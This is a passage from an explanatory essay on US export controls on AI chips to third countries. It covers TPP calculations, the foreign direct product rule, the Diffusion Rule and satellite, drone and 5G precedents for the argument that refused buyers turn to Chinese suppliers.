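# Export controls on AI chips in third countries: the diffusion rule and competition from Chinese suppliers

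## AI chips, US export controls and the argument about third countries

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, with China as the target. Controls on sales to China achieve little if buyers elsewhere can pass the chips on, so US officials have also had to decide what third countries, meaning any country other than the United States and China, may have. This is fairly easy for close allies but harder for countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, which buy American technology, do a great deal of business with China and want large data centres. If the United States supplies these countries freely, Chinese companies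 may obtain the chips or rent computing power there, but if it refuses, the countries may turn to a Chinese supplier.

### What the chips do and who makes them

Most of the computation in an AI model is multiplication. The model contains billions of numbers, called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies them by numbers that represent the user's text or image and adds up the results. An AI chip carries out a very large number of these steps at the same time. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips, including the H100 (2022), and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Nvidia's American competitors include AMD and Google. Huawei, which designs the Ascend series, is the leading Chinese designer.

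Training a model means setting its parameters by trial and correction over an enormous number of examples, which requires large clusters of chips. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. A single H100 running constantly at its full rated speed for 16-bit numbers, just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about ten years to do that. A thousand H100s would need less than four days at that speed, but longer in practice because no cluster runs at full speed.

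Memory is the other constraint. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and one H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes five chips just to store the model. The chips must constantly exchange results, so the connections between them matter nearly as much as the chips themselves. Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists a speed of 900 gigabytes a second for its dedicated link, compared with 128 for the standard connector.

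Running a finished model (inference) takes far less computing per answer than training it. But a popular service answers millions of people, so the quality of its chips affects how much it costs to run. Nvidia, citing April 2026 benchmarks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of generating a million tokens (word fragments) with one open model at about nine cents on the H100 and two cents on its newer B200, with different software on each. An inferior chip can often do the same job, but doing so costs more and uses more electricity.

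### Total processing performance

To decide which chips to control, US officials needed a single number for chip power. The present one comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

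TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, so the speed on a datasheet normally includes it already. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longest input to the multiplication. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by bit length puts the different speeds on one scale.

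For the H100, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. A footnote in Nvidia's datasheet explains that speeds without sparsity are half as high, and BIS counts only those lower, "dense" speeds. So:

- 8-bit numbers: 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
- 16-bit numbers: 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.
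- 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for physical simulation and which Nvidia lists without the sparsity shortcut: 67 × 64 = 4,288.

If the results differ, the highest one counts. The H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the strictest category. Overlooking the sparsity footnote gives twice the correct value.

BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls into the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92. Without that provision, a buyer could get round the limit by buying more small chips, since three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each add up to 4,800.

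### How a US rule binds a sale between two other countries

The legal authority for the controls is a 2018 statute. The U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President* directs the President to control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, whether the person moving them is American or foreign. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as when a dealer in Dubai sells H100 servers to a buyer in Kazakhstan. An in-country transfer is a sale between two companies in the same foreign country, such as Malaysia. The goods remain under US jurisdiction in both cases.

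A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Dubai never touches American soil. The foreign direct product rule brings it under US law all the same. In the older version that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out, the test for an AI chip has three parts:

- The chip is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or it comes from a plant where some essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. Testing equipment counts.
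- The chip meets the performance limits for AI chips.
- The seller knows that the chip, or a computer containing it, is going to China or Macau.

Advanced chip plants everywhere depend on American machinery and design software, so the first condition covers practically every leading AI chip. BIS has since widened the third condition, the destination.

An item that meets the test is "subject to" the US regulations, but whether a particular sale needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for the transaction, depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. The U.S. Code provides for other departments to take part in the licensing decision, forbids any fee and records Congress's view that a decision should generally take about 30 days. It also allows the Commerce Secretary to attach conditions to a licence, on foreign as well as American parties, and to suspend or revoke it. A licence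 requirement is not a ban, and an applicant's chances depend largely on the review policy that BIS announces with it. Under a "presumption of approval", an applicant can expect a licence unless officials find a reason to refuse, and under a "presumption of denial", a refusal unless they find a reason to approve.

Even a foreign company with no office in the United States has a reason to comply. Under the same statute, the Commerce Secretary keeps a list of foreign persons whom the government considers a threat and can cut them off from controlled American goods, which is a severe penalty for a chip plant or a data centre operator.

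### From October 2022 to the third-country rule

The first AI-chip controls date from 7 October 2022 and applied to China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified them by citing China's rapid development of supercomputers and its stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The controls covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. A year after the first controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced a revision that dropped the connection limit and added performance density as a criterion.

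That revision, which took effect on 17 November 2023, also extended the controls to third countries. BIS said it did this to hinder diversion, particularly through countries with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI, and in response to public reporting that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

The new licence requirement was based on existing US country lists. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS exempted any country that was also on either of two lists of partners, A:5 and A:6.

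| Destination | Buyer | Treatment from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and the rest of D:5 | Anyone | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Other D:1 and D:4 countries, such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Company with no parent in D:5 or Macau | Licence, presumption of approval |
| Other D:1 and D:4 countries | Company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Licence, presumption of denial |
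| All other countries, including Malaysia | Company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Licence |
| All other countries | Anyone else | No licence under this rule |

Weaker data-centre chips went into a second category with lighter rules. A seller could ship them to China after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for an objection, and could ship them to the other listed countries without notifying BIS.

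The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so that it covered chips going to any of the newly listed countries, and chips going anywhere in the world for a company with a Chinese parent. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the provision on companies with Chinese parents had applied since November 2023 and still did. According to Quartz (2026), the underlying concern was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to acquire restricted chips.

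The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide and set quotas for many countries, but BIS never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule of November 2026 formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement to five more countries and covered data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

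### The vacuum argument

Objections on commercial grounds began with the first rule. In comments that BIS answered in 2023, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by the controls. Another commenter wrote that the controls had already significantly boosted China's own materials suppliers. BIS shared the concern about unilateral US controls and accepted that Chinese firms might try to fill gaps in the market. It defended its approach by saying that it had targeted "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make itself, and it asked the public for specific information on what Chinese industry could produce.

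Those comments dealt mainly with China and with semiconductors in general. Applied to AI chips in third countries, the argument needs five premises:

1. A country that the United States refuses still wants to build.
2. A rival can supply enough chips of sufficient quality.
3. The rival chooses to export them.
4. The buyer then stays with the rival.
5. That loss outweighs what the restriction protects.

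If all five are true, the restriction costs the United States more than it protects.

Premise 1 is about demand. A government that cannot get Nvidia chips on the terms it wants might buy elsewhere, but it might also wait, build something smaller, rent computing power abroad or accept the American terms.

Premise 2 involves both quantity and quality, and because training takes place on clusters, both apply to whole systems. A supplier that can fill one showcase data centre may be unable to fill ten. Using more chips can partly make up for slower ones, provided that the connections and software are good enough and the buyer can pay for the power.

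Premise 3 is separate because Chinese companies want AI chips too, and each chip Huawei exports leaves one fewer for customers in China. Huawei or the Chinese government may or may not accept a smaller supply at home to win a foreign market.

Premise 4 depends on lock-in, the cost of changing supplier once software, staff and data centres are built around one maker's chips. Programmers write code for a particular chip's software tools, and the connections between chips are often also proprietary. Because of lock-in, losing a first sale can mean losing later sales too. Lock-in also makes Nvidia's existing customers less likely to switch.

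Premise 5 differs from the first four because it compares revenue, influence and technical standards with military risk, and there is no common unit for measuring them. Someone can accept the first four premises and still reject the fifth.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises work together. Let L be the loss to the United States if a country does go over to the rival for good, and V the value of what the restriction protects. Let p₁ to p₄ be the probabilities of the first four premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The restriction then costs more than it protects when

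p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × L > V

Suppose, for illustration, that each probability is 0.8. Their product is about 0.41, so L must be at least 2.4 times V for the argument to succeed. The case can therefore be weak when L is modest, even if each of the four premises is quite likely. If L is large enough, the argument can succeed even where a switch is improbable. The values will also differ between countries.

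### Foreign availability, the legal relative of premise 2

US export control law has taken foreign supply into account for decades. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 768*, "foreign availability" exists when an item is available in fact to the country concerned, comes from a non-US source, is available in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective, and is of comparable quality to the American item. Comparable quality means that the two items are similar in function, technical approach, performance, service life and whatever else led the government to control the item.

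A company that believes a control is pointless can submit evidence such as foreign catalogues, production figures or eyewitness statements. Once BIS opens an assessment, the Commerce Secretary has four months to decide. If the Secretary finds that foreign availability exists, the control is removed or the disputed licence is approved, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the President issues a national security override. A President who issues an override must negotiate with the supplying country's government to end the availability.

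The criteria overlap with premise 2 and, through "available in fact", with premise 3. They do not include lock-in, and the override leaves it to the President to weigh the costs in premise 5. The criteria also differ from the argument in defining sufficient quantity as enough to defeat the purpose of the control. If the United States requires licenses for chip exports to the UAE to keep the chips from leaking to China, no number of Huawei chips on sale in Abu Dhabi would defeat that purpose, though enough of them would defeat a control meant to limit the UAE's own computing power.

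It is also doubtful that the procedure covers AI chips. Part 768 applies only to items controlled for national security reasons, and BIS's 2023 rule placed AI chips under "regional stability" and anti-terrorism controls, which the regulations treat as separate from national security. Part 768 is also out of date, since its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania alongside China and Russia. The 2018 statute is broader and requires the Commerce Secretary to establish a process for assessing foreign availability and a mechanism to address it, without distinguishing between reasons for control.

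### The case for restricting supply

Supporters of restriction point out that Chinese companies want more computing power than they can lawfully buy, and could get it from chips in third countries. In 2023, BIS described the threat to the United States as the military use of advanced AI models, which could support unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, cyber attacks and guidance for hypersonic weapons, and help design weapons of mass destruction.

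Controlled chips can reach Chinese users through diversion, which means moving them to a buyer or use that the rules forbid, usually through a third country. For instance, a local company might order servers for a data centre that it never builds, then resell them. The original seller may have acted in good faith, and US officials have few ways to trace the servers once they are abroad. Officials also have fewer records to check when more chips enter a country without a licence.

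Remote access lets a customer use chips over a network without possessing them, so it needs no smuggling. An engineer in Shanghai can train a model on servers in Malaysia without any chip crossing a border. Export law deals with the movement of items, so it was hard to apply to remote access. In 2023 BIS required a licence for chips going to Chinese-owned data centres anywhere, because it feared that Chinese companies would set up cloud services abroad to continue training their models. For data centres with Chinese customers but other owners, it asked the cloud industry for comments on possible rules, including a duty to identify customers. BIS left this kind of access largely unrestricted until November 2026.

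The other half of the case is that requiring a licence gives a government bargaining power it would lack if its companies could sell freely. It can ask for security measures, inspections or distance from Chinese firms, and can threaten to withhold the next shipment. The Diffusion Rule relied on this power. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes one aim of the rule as access to the most advanced models and large chip clusters for those willing to accept safety and security terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists terms for approved data centre operators, including checks on ownership and personnel, supply chain security and compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services.

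This half of the case depends on the buyer having no other supplier, which nearly contradicts premises 2 and 3. An American threat to withhold chips carries little weight in a country where Huawei can and will deliver good ones in quantity. The threat is strong where Huawei cannot, but then there is also no rival to replace American suppliers.

The diversion argument also depends on Chinese production. If Chinese plants make few good chips, companies in China have a strong reason to seek Nvidia's abroad and Huawei has little to spare for export, although Beijing could still decide to export for political reasons. If output grows, diverted chips matter less to China, and Huawei's offers to third countries become more credible.

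## Three earlier cases: satellites, armed drones and 5G networks

Critics of AI chip controls often argue from precedent. In *H200*, a short essay on earlier US export controls, James Lewis names satellites and drones among the markets American companies lost because of them, and he expects similar results from the Diffusion Rule. In the version published by the think tank CEPA, he predicts that chip controls will probably strengthen China's own AI and chip industry. Huawei's 5G equipment often comes up in the same debate, although the United States had no 5G network of its own to withhold from other countries.

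### Satellites

Before 1996 the State Department controlled exports of commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules for weapons. That year the government moved communications satellites to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, and a Chinese Long March rocket failed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American manufacturer, reviewed the failure with Chinese engineers. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the main official study of what followed, cites the Defense Department's view that the American engineers very likely led China to the true cause. Knowledge that makes a space rocket reliable can also improve a ballistic missile, and Congress put satellites and their parts back on the munitions list from March 1999.

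China could no longer buy American satellites, or launch other countries' satellites if they contained controlled American parts. Customers elsewhere could still buy American satellites, but had to wait. Between 2003 and 2006 the State Department denied only about 1% of the surveyed companies' licence applications. But a manufacturer needed a technical assistance agreement before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and the average time to approve one rose from 52 days to 106 over the same years.

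In 2001 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, announced a version of its Spacebus satellite without controlled US parts. It marketed this version as "ITAR-free", and the first one went up on a Long March in 2005. Meanwhile the American share of the world market fell, by an amount that depends on the measure:

| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
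| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

Launches of large low-orbit constellations, mostly American-built, raised the launch numbers in the late 1990s and then stopped. Revenue includes government satellites, and foreign companies can hardly compete for those the US government buys. The geostationary figures, which show a fall of ten percentage points, are therefore the best guide to competition between manufacturers.

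Industry estimates of the damage were much higher. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay in The Space Review, reported a fall from 83% to 50% and estimated that American manufacturers had lost between $2.5 billion and $6.0 billion since 1999. Roughly half of that loss was Chinese orders that went to European and Israeli suppliers, and the rest was contracts elsewhere that US companies had chosen not to bid for. According to the essay, Arabsat, a satellite operator owned by Arab governments, chose the European manufacturer Astrium over Lockheed Martin in 2003, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Astrium had little or no "ITAR-free" line, so Arabsat avoided American paperwork for the satellite as a whole but probably still got some American parts.

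Two official surveys asked companies how much they had lost because of export controls. Companies in the Air Force study reported $2.35 billion in lost sales over four years, about 1% of the industry's revenue. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) report *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), 995 organisations that used the export control system estimated combined losses of between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. One supplier told BIS that for customers in allied countries it was "the supplier of last choice". These estimates may be too high, because the companies wanted looser rules and nobody checked whether the customers would otherwise have bought from American suppliers. But companies cannot report sales they never heard about, and the Air Force study left such missed opportunities out of its total.

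Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, published by the think tank CSIS, argues that people overstate the harm the rules did. The industry books a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Much of the revenue in the "before" period therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. The steepest decline coincided with the telecommunications bust, which bankrupted several American satellite companies. Europe and China also had military and industrial reasons to build up their own manufacturers regardless of US policy. In 2013, with the rules still in force, the US share of revenue reached 69%, higher than before 1999.

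The recovery is less impressive than it looks, although the point about timing is a good one. The Satellite Industry Association's *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2015) attributes 75% of American satellite manufacturing revenue in 2014 to US government contracts. Its revenue figures give a US share of 57% in 2009 and 52% to 56% in the next three years, so 2013 was exceptional. American companies won 65% of commercial geostationary orders in 2013 and 57% in 2014. Orders and launches are not strictly comparable, but these numbers suggest a modest loss that US manufacturers had not clearly made up.

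The FAA's *Semi-Annual Launch Report* (2010), from the US agency that licenses commercial launches, counted ten "ITAR-free" satellites launched between 2005 and September 2010. They made up 9% of all geostationary communications satellites launched in that period, while satellites with American parts made up 83%. Thales built five and the China Academy of Space Technology the other five, for operators in China, Indonesia, Venezuela, Nigeria and a group of African countries.

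Price was a large part of the attraction. The Thales version reportedly cost about 6% more to make, or $12 million on a $200 million satellite, but a Chinese launch was $15 million to $45 million cheaper than a European or Russian one. *Loral Urges U.S. To Block Thales Alenia Use of Chinese Launcher* reports that Thales and the Chinese launch company won an Indonesian order in 2007 against a joint offer from Loral and Europe's Arianespace.

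The Chinese-built satellites were less reliable. By October 2010, two satellites of China's newest model had stopped working, and a third had a fault that might shorten its life by five years. Nigeria, an early customer, was still due to receive two more from the same maker.

In August 2013 SpaceNews reported that Thales had admitted that American suppliers had been misclassifying ITAR-controlled parts as commercial since about 2000. By then the State Department had been investigating for several years, and Thales had dropped its line of satellites sold as free of controlled American parts. At least some of those satellites had therefore contained such parts, so the apparent European substitute was partly a case of diversion through suppliers' errors.

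Congress authorised a reform in early 2013, and BIS published the new rules in May 2014, as SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014) reported. Control over most commercial satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce Department that November. Companies could now export many of them without a licence to close allies, including 13 of the 20 countries where American space companies had the most customers. The ban on exports to China stayed. As Hoffner points out, China had been the main market for "ITAR-free" satellites, so the reform did not give American companies that market back.

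The satellite case supports the vacuum argument's claims that demand would persist and that a rival would be willing to sell. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the rival could keep supplying. The balance of harms is unknown, and Hoffner says the rules' effect on China's progress still needs research. Lewis adds a loss that market shares don't measure, which is the access dozens of US experts had to inspect China's rockets while it was launching American satellites.

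### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a 1987 agreement among supplier countries that aims to stop the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest class, Category I, covers systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, as DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020) explains, and members agree to refuse nearly all exports of them. The regime counts a large drone as a missile because it has no pilot. The American Reaper falls into Category I. The smaller Predator does not, but US policy on armed drones was stricter than the regime required. Officials turned down a Jordanian request for Predators in 2014 and sold the United Arab Emirates only an unarmed version.

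China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime. It says that it follows the regime's guidelines anyway and that its export drones fall just short of Category I, according to an article by three political scientists reprinted in the magazine Majalla. The best known of these drones are the CH-4 and the Wing Loong, which carry missiles and resemble the Predator and Reaper. The investment site Financial Sense lists Pakistan, Iraq, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the UAE among the countries that bought Chinese armed drones.

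Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020). Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. The United States exported armed drones to one country in those years.

The underlying study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2022), uses yearly data on countries from 1994 to 2019 to examine what made them likely to seek and obtain armed drones. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain them, which the study attributes to China's entry into the export market. This is better evidence than any from the satellite dispute because it compares the same kinds of country before and after China entered the market.

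Some of the 11 buyers would not have bought American drones anyway, either because they could not afford them or because Washington would have refused the sale under almost any policy. *China's Drone Diplomacy*, a scholarly chapter on these sales, gives both low cost and the lack of suppliers such as the United States as reasons for buying Chinese drones. The think tank CNAS concludes in *Proliferated Drones* that American restraint did not significantly slow the spread of drones, since buyers could go to China or Israel. This is a stronger objection to the refusals than lost revenue, because they were meant to slow that spread. In 2016 the Obama administration tried to agree export standards with other suppliers. According to the Center for Public Integrity, 53 countries supported the idea, but China never joined the talks and they failed.

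Washington also lost influence over how buyers used the weapons. According to a 2018 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, American sales come with conditions on use, which the United States can enforce by cutting off spare parts and ammunition, whereas China sets no such conditions. This matters to the last premise of the vacuum argument. Refusing a sale may be worthwhile if it keeps armed drones from a government, but if the government gets them anyway, the United States loses its leverage and gains very little.

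Buyers were not always satisfied with the Chinese drones. In 2019 the US-led coalition in Iraq reported that maintenance problems had left only one of the country's more than ten CH-4s fully fit for use. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale that year.

CNAS (2017) had urged the Trump administration to treat drones more like ordinary aircraft, and in July 2020 the administration partly did so, announcing that it would handle drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they were outside Category I. Officials could then judge each sale on its merits. In November the administration notified Congress of a plan to sell the UAE up to 18 MQ-9Bs, a newer relative of the Reaper, for about $3 billion, alongside F-35 fighters. The UAE suspended talks on the package in December 2021, after disagreements that included American worries about its use of Huawei equipment. It then took delivery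 of Turkish drones, and Saudi Arabia signed a large contract with the same Turkish company, Baykar, in 2023. Qatar chose American drones instead, and the State Department approved its request for eight MQ-9Bs in March 2025. Gulf governments were clearly not tied to Chinese suppliers, but allowing them to buy American drones did not guarantee that they would.

Turkey's experience does not fully support either side. Lewis says that Turkey built its own drone industry because the United States refused to sell it drones, and Baykar's TB2 has since become one of the most widely exported armed drones. Turkish drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. A refusal can therefore create a new supplier, which need not be China. But Turkey belongs to the missile regime, which left the market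 for small armed drones open to its members. The TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I limit, and the United States stayed out of that market largely by choice. The early TB2 also relied on a Canadian camera, which Baykar had to replace when Canada suspended exports in 2020.

### 5G networks

By the time 5G arrived, no American company made the full range of radio equipment for a mobile network. Lucent had merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola had sold its network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011. Operators that wanted 5G usually compared the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE with Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. The research firm Dell'Oro put Huawei's share of the world telecoms equipment market at about 31% in 2020, roughly twice that of Ericsson or Nokia.

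Huawei often charged less than its European competitors, and its customers, including operators in poor countries, could get a loan along with the network. In 2004 the state-owned China Development Bank agreed to provide a $10 billion credit line to support Huawei's foreign sales, and it raised the amount to $30 billion in 2009. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2019 that Huawei had received as much as $75 billion in state support, counting loans, credit lines, tax breaks, grants and cheap land. Huawei disputed the figure. The company also spent heavily on research and made good 5G equipment, so state support does not fully explain its success.

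Operators found it hard to switch suppliers. Most early 5G networks ran on top of the operator's existing 4G network, and equipment from one maker worked best with other equipment from that maker, so an operator with Huawei 4G had a practical reason to buy Huawei 5G. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, but gave operators until the end of 2027 to do so. In the United States, where the buyers of Chinese equipment were mostly small rural operators, the Federal Communications Commission estimated in 2022 that replacing it would cost about $5 billion.

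The 5G case shows that a Chinese company with state finance can win a market in which every Western supplier is free to sell. Looser export rules would have made no difference. Because there was no American refusal to sell, the case does not test the claim that such a refusal drives buyers to a rival. The comparison with AI chips is also imperfect, because the leading AI chip supplier is American and benefits from lock-in.

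Huawei was vulnerable too, because it relied on foreign-made chips. In January 2020 Britain decided to let the company keep a limited role in its 5G networks, but it reversed that decision after new American controls cut Huawei off from those chips.

### When a rival replaced the refused supply

The replacements that lasted were those the United States could not block by restricting their components. Chinese drones and satellites kept selling. Thales discontinued its satellite after an investigation of the satellite's American parts, and Huawei lost the British market after the United States cut off its chips. A rival's current products therefore matter less than what it could keep making if the United States used the foreign direct product rule against it.

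Buyers accepted drones smaller than the Reaper and satellites with a poor record when the price, the financing or a cheap launch made up for the lower quality. The foreign availability test in US law requires comparable quality, so it would miss some of these sales and be a poor guide to whether a refused customer will go elsewhere.

The quantities were also small. Ten satellites in less than six years is fewer than two a year. China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries over a decade, or about 22 a year, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count cited by the University of Pennsylvania. Sales on that scale took little away from China's own forces and operators. Large data centres, however, need chips by the thousand, and Chinese AI companies want the same chips.

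The ban on satellites for China and the limits on armed drones also lasted long enough for a competitor to develop a product and find customers, and buyers could expect the restrictions to continue. When Washington only took longer to approve sales, as with Arabsat, some customers also left, but they went to established European manufacturers.

The three cases also differed in how easily buyers could leave the new supplier. An air force can fly Chinese, Turkish and American drones side by side, and a satellite operator can choose a different manufacturer for each purchase, but a mobile operator cannot change its network so easily. Lock-in was therefore weak for drones and satellites, where there was an American refusal, and strong for 5G, where there was none. The vacuum argument about AI chips depends on both a refusal and strong lock-in, and none of these precedents had both.

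## How the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have worked

Earlier US controls on AI chips determined which buyers needed a licence, and the Diffusion Rule would also have limited how much computing power most countries could buy. The Biden administration announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and published the full text as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). "Diffusion" here means the spread of advanced chips and models around the world. BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

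### The drafters' reasons

BIS reasoned that a government can influence who trains the most advanced AI models by controlling where large clusters of chips go. Training such models takes large clusters, and leading developers were increasing the scale severalfold each year. The 2022 and 2023 controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips from hostile military and intelligence services, while the new rule dealt with large numbers of chips going to everyone else.

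BIS named three effects on US interests, one that favors restricting exports and two that favor allowing them. Exporting the most advanced models, or the means to make them, increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally. But the world will miss much of the economic and social benefit of AI unless trustworthy foreign buyers can get chips in large quantities. American developers may also need large clusters abroad to keep their lead.

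A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where the chips were going and attach conditions. BIS also wanted the largest clusters and most capable models to spread in stages, so that officials could study the risks of each generation and develop safeguards before it became widespread. Besides the military uses it had cited in 2023, BIS was concerned about mass surveillance and about models that help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons.

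The administration also had a commercial aim. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models, the most advanced at any given time, in the United States and closely allied countries.

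### A licence requirement for every country

The rule required a licence to export, re-export or transfer any chip in the strictest category to any destination, and it extended the foreign direct product rule worldwide. The weaker data-centre chips stayed under the 2023 country lists. Powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards, needed no licence outside the arms-embargoed countries.

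BIS then made exceptions. One, for supply chains, let private companies receive chips without a licence in order to develop, manufacture or store them, so a factory in Malaysia could keep assembling servers for customers elsewhere. The other exceptions depended mostly on the buyer's country.

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured partners | In the EU: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden. Elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No licence and no cap, if the buyer signed a certificate |
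| Middle group | All countries in neither of the other groups, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE | Limited quantities, by several routes |
| Arms-embargoed countries | Country Group D:5, which includes China, and Macau | Licence, presumption of denial, as before |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the middle group at about 120 countries. The licence requirement had applied to Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2023, so only the limits on quantity were new for them, while both the requirement and the limits were new for Poland and Malaysia.

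BIS used two criteria to choose favoured partners. The government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. BIS did not explain how it applied these criteria to particular countries. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the favoured list. The other 17, including Austria, Czechia, Greece, Poland, Portugal and the three Baltic states, were in the middle group.

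A buyer in a partner country also had to be headquartered in a partner country, as did its ultimate parent. The German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify. Qualifying buyers had to certify that, without BIS's permission, they would not pass the chips to anyone based outside the partner countries or rent them to companies from outside them for training the most advanced models. A German company would therefore have needed permission to move its chips to a data centre in Poland, even though both countries belong to the EU's single market.

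### Small orders

A middle-group buyer could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million each calendar year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832. These chips did not count against any national limit. The White House expected this exception to cover the overwhelming majority of orders, especially from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

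BIS added conditions to stop buyers from accumulating large clusters this way. The annual limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and the exception did not cover resale within the country. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the seller had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s).

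The drafting left some doubt about whether the small-order exception applied in the Gulf. Its text excluded only arms-embargoed countries and companies based there. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also amended a general list of the exceptions that exporters could use for AI chips going to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The small-order exception was not on that list, which, read literally, would have ruled out licence-free small orders to both countries. This was probably an oversight, since the White House described the exception as worldwide, but BIS (2025) did not publish a correction.

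### The country allocation

For anything larger, the ordinary route was a licence. BIS gave each middle-group country an allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

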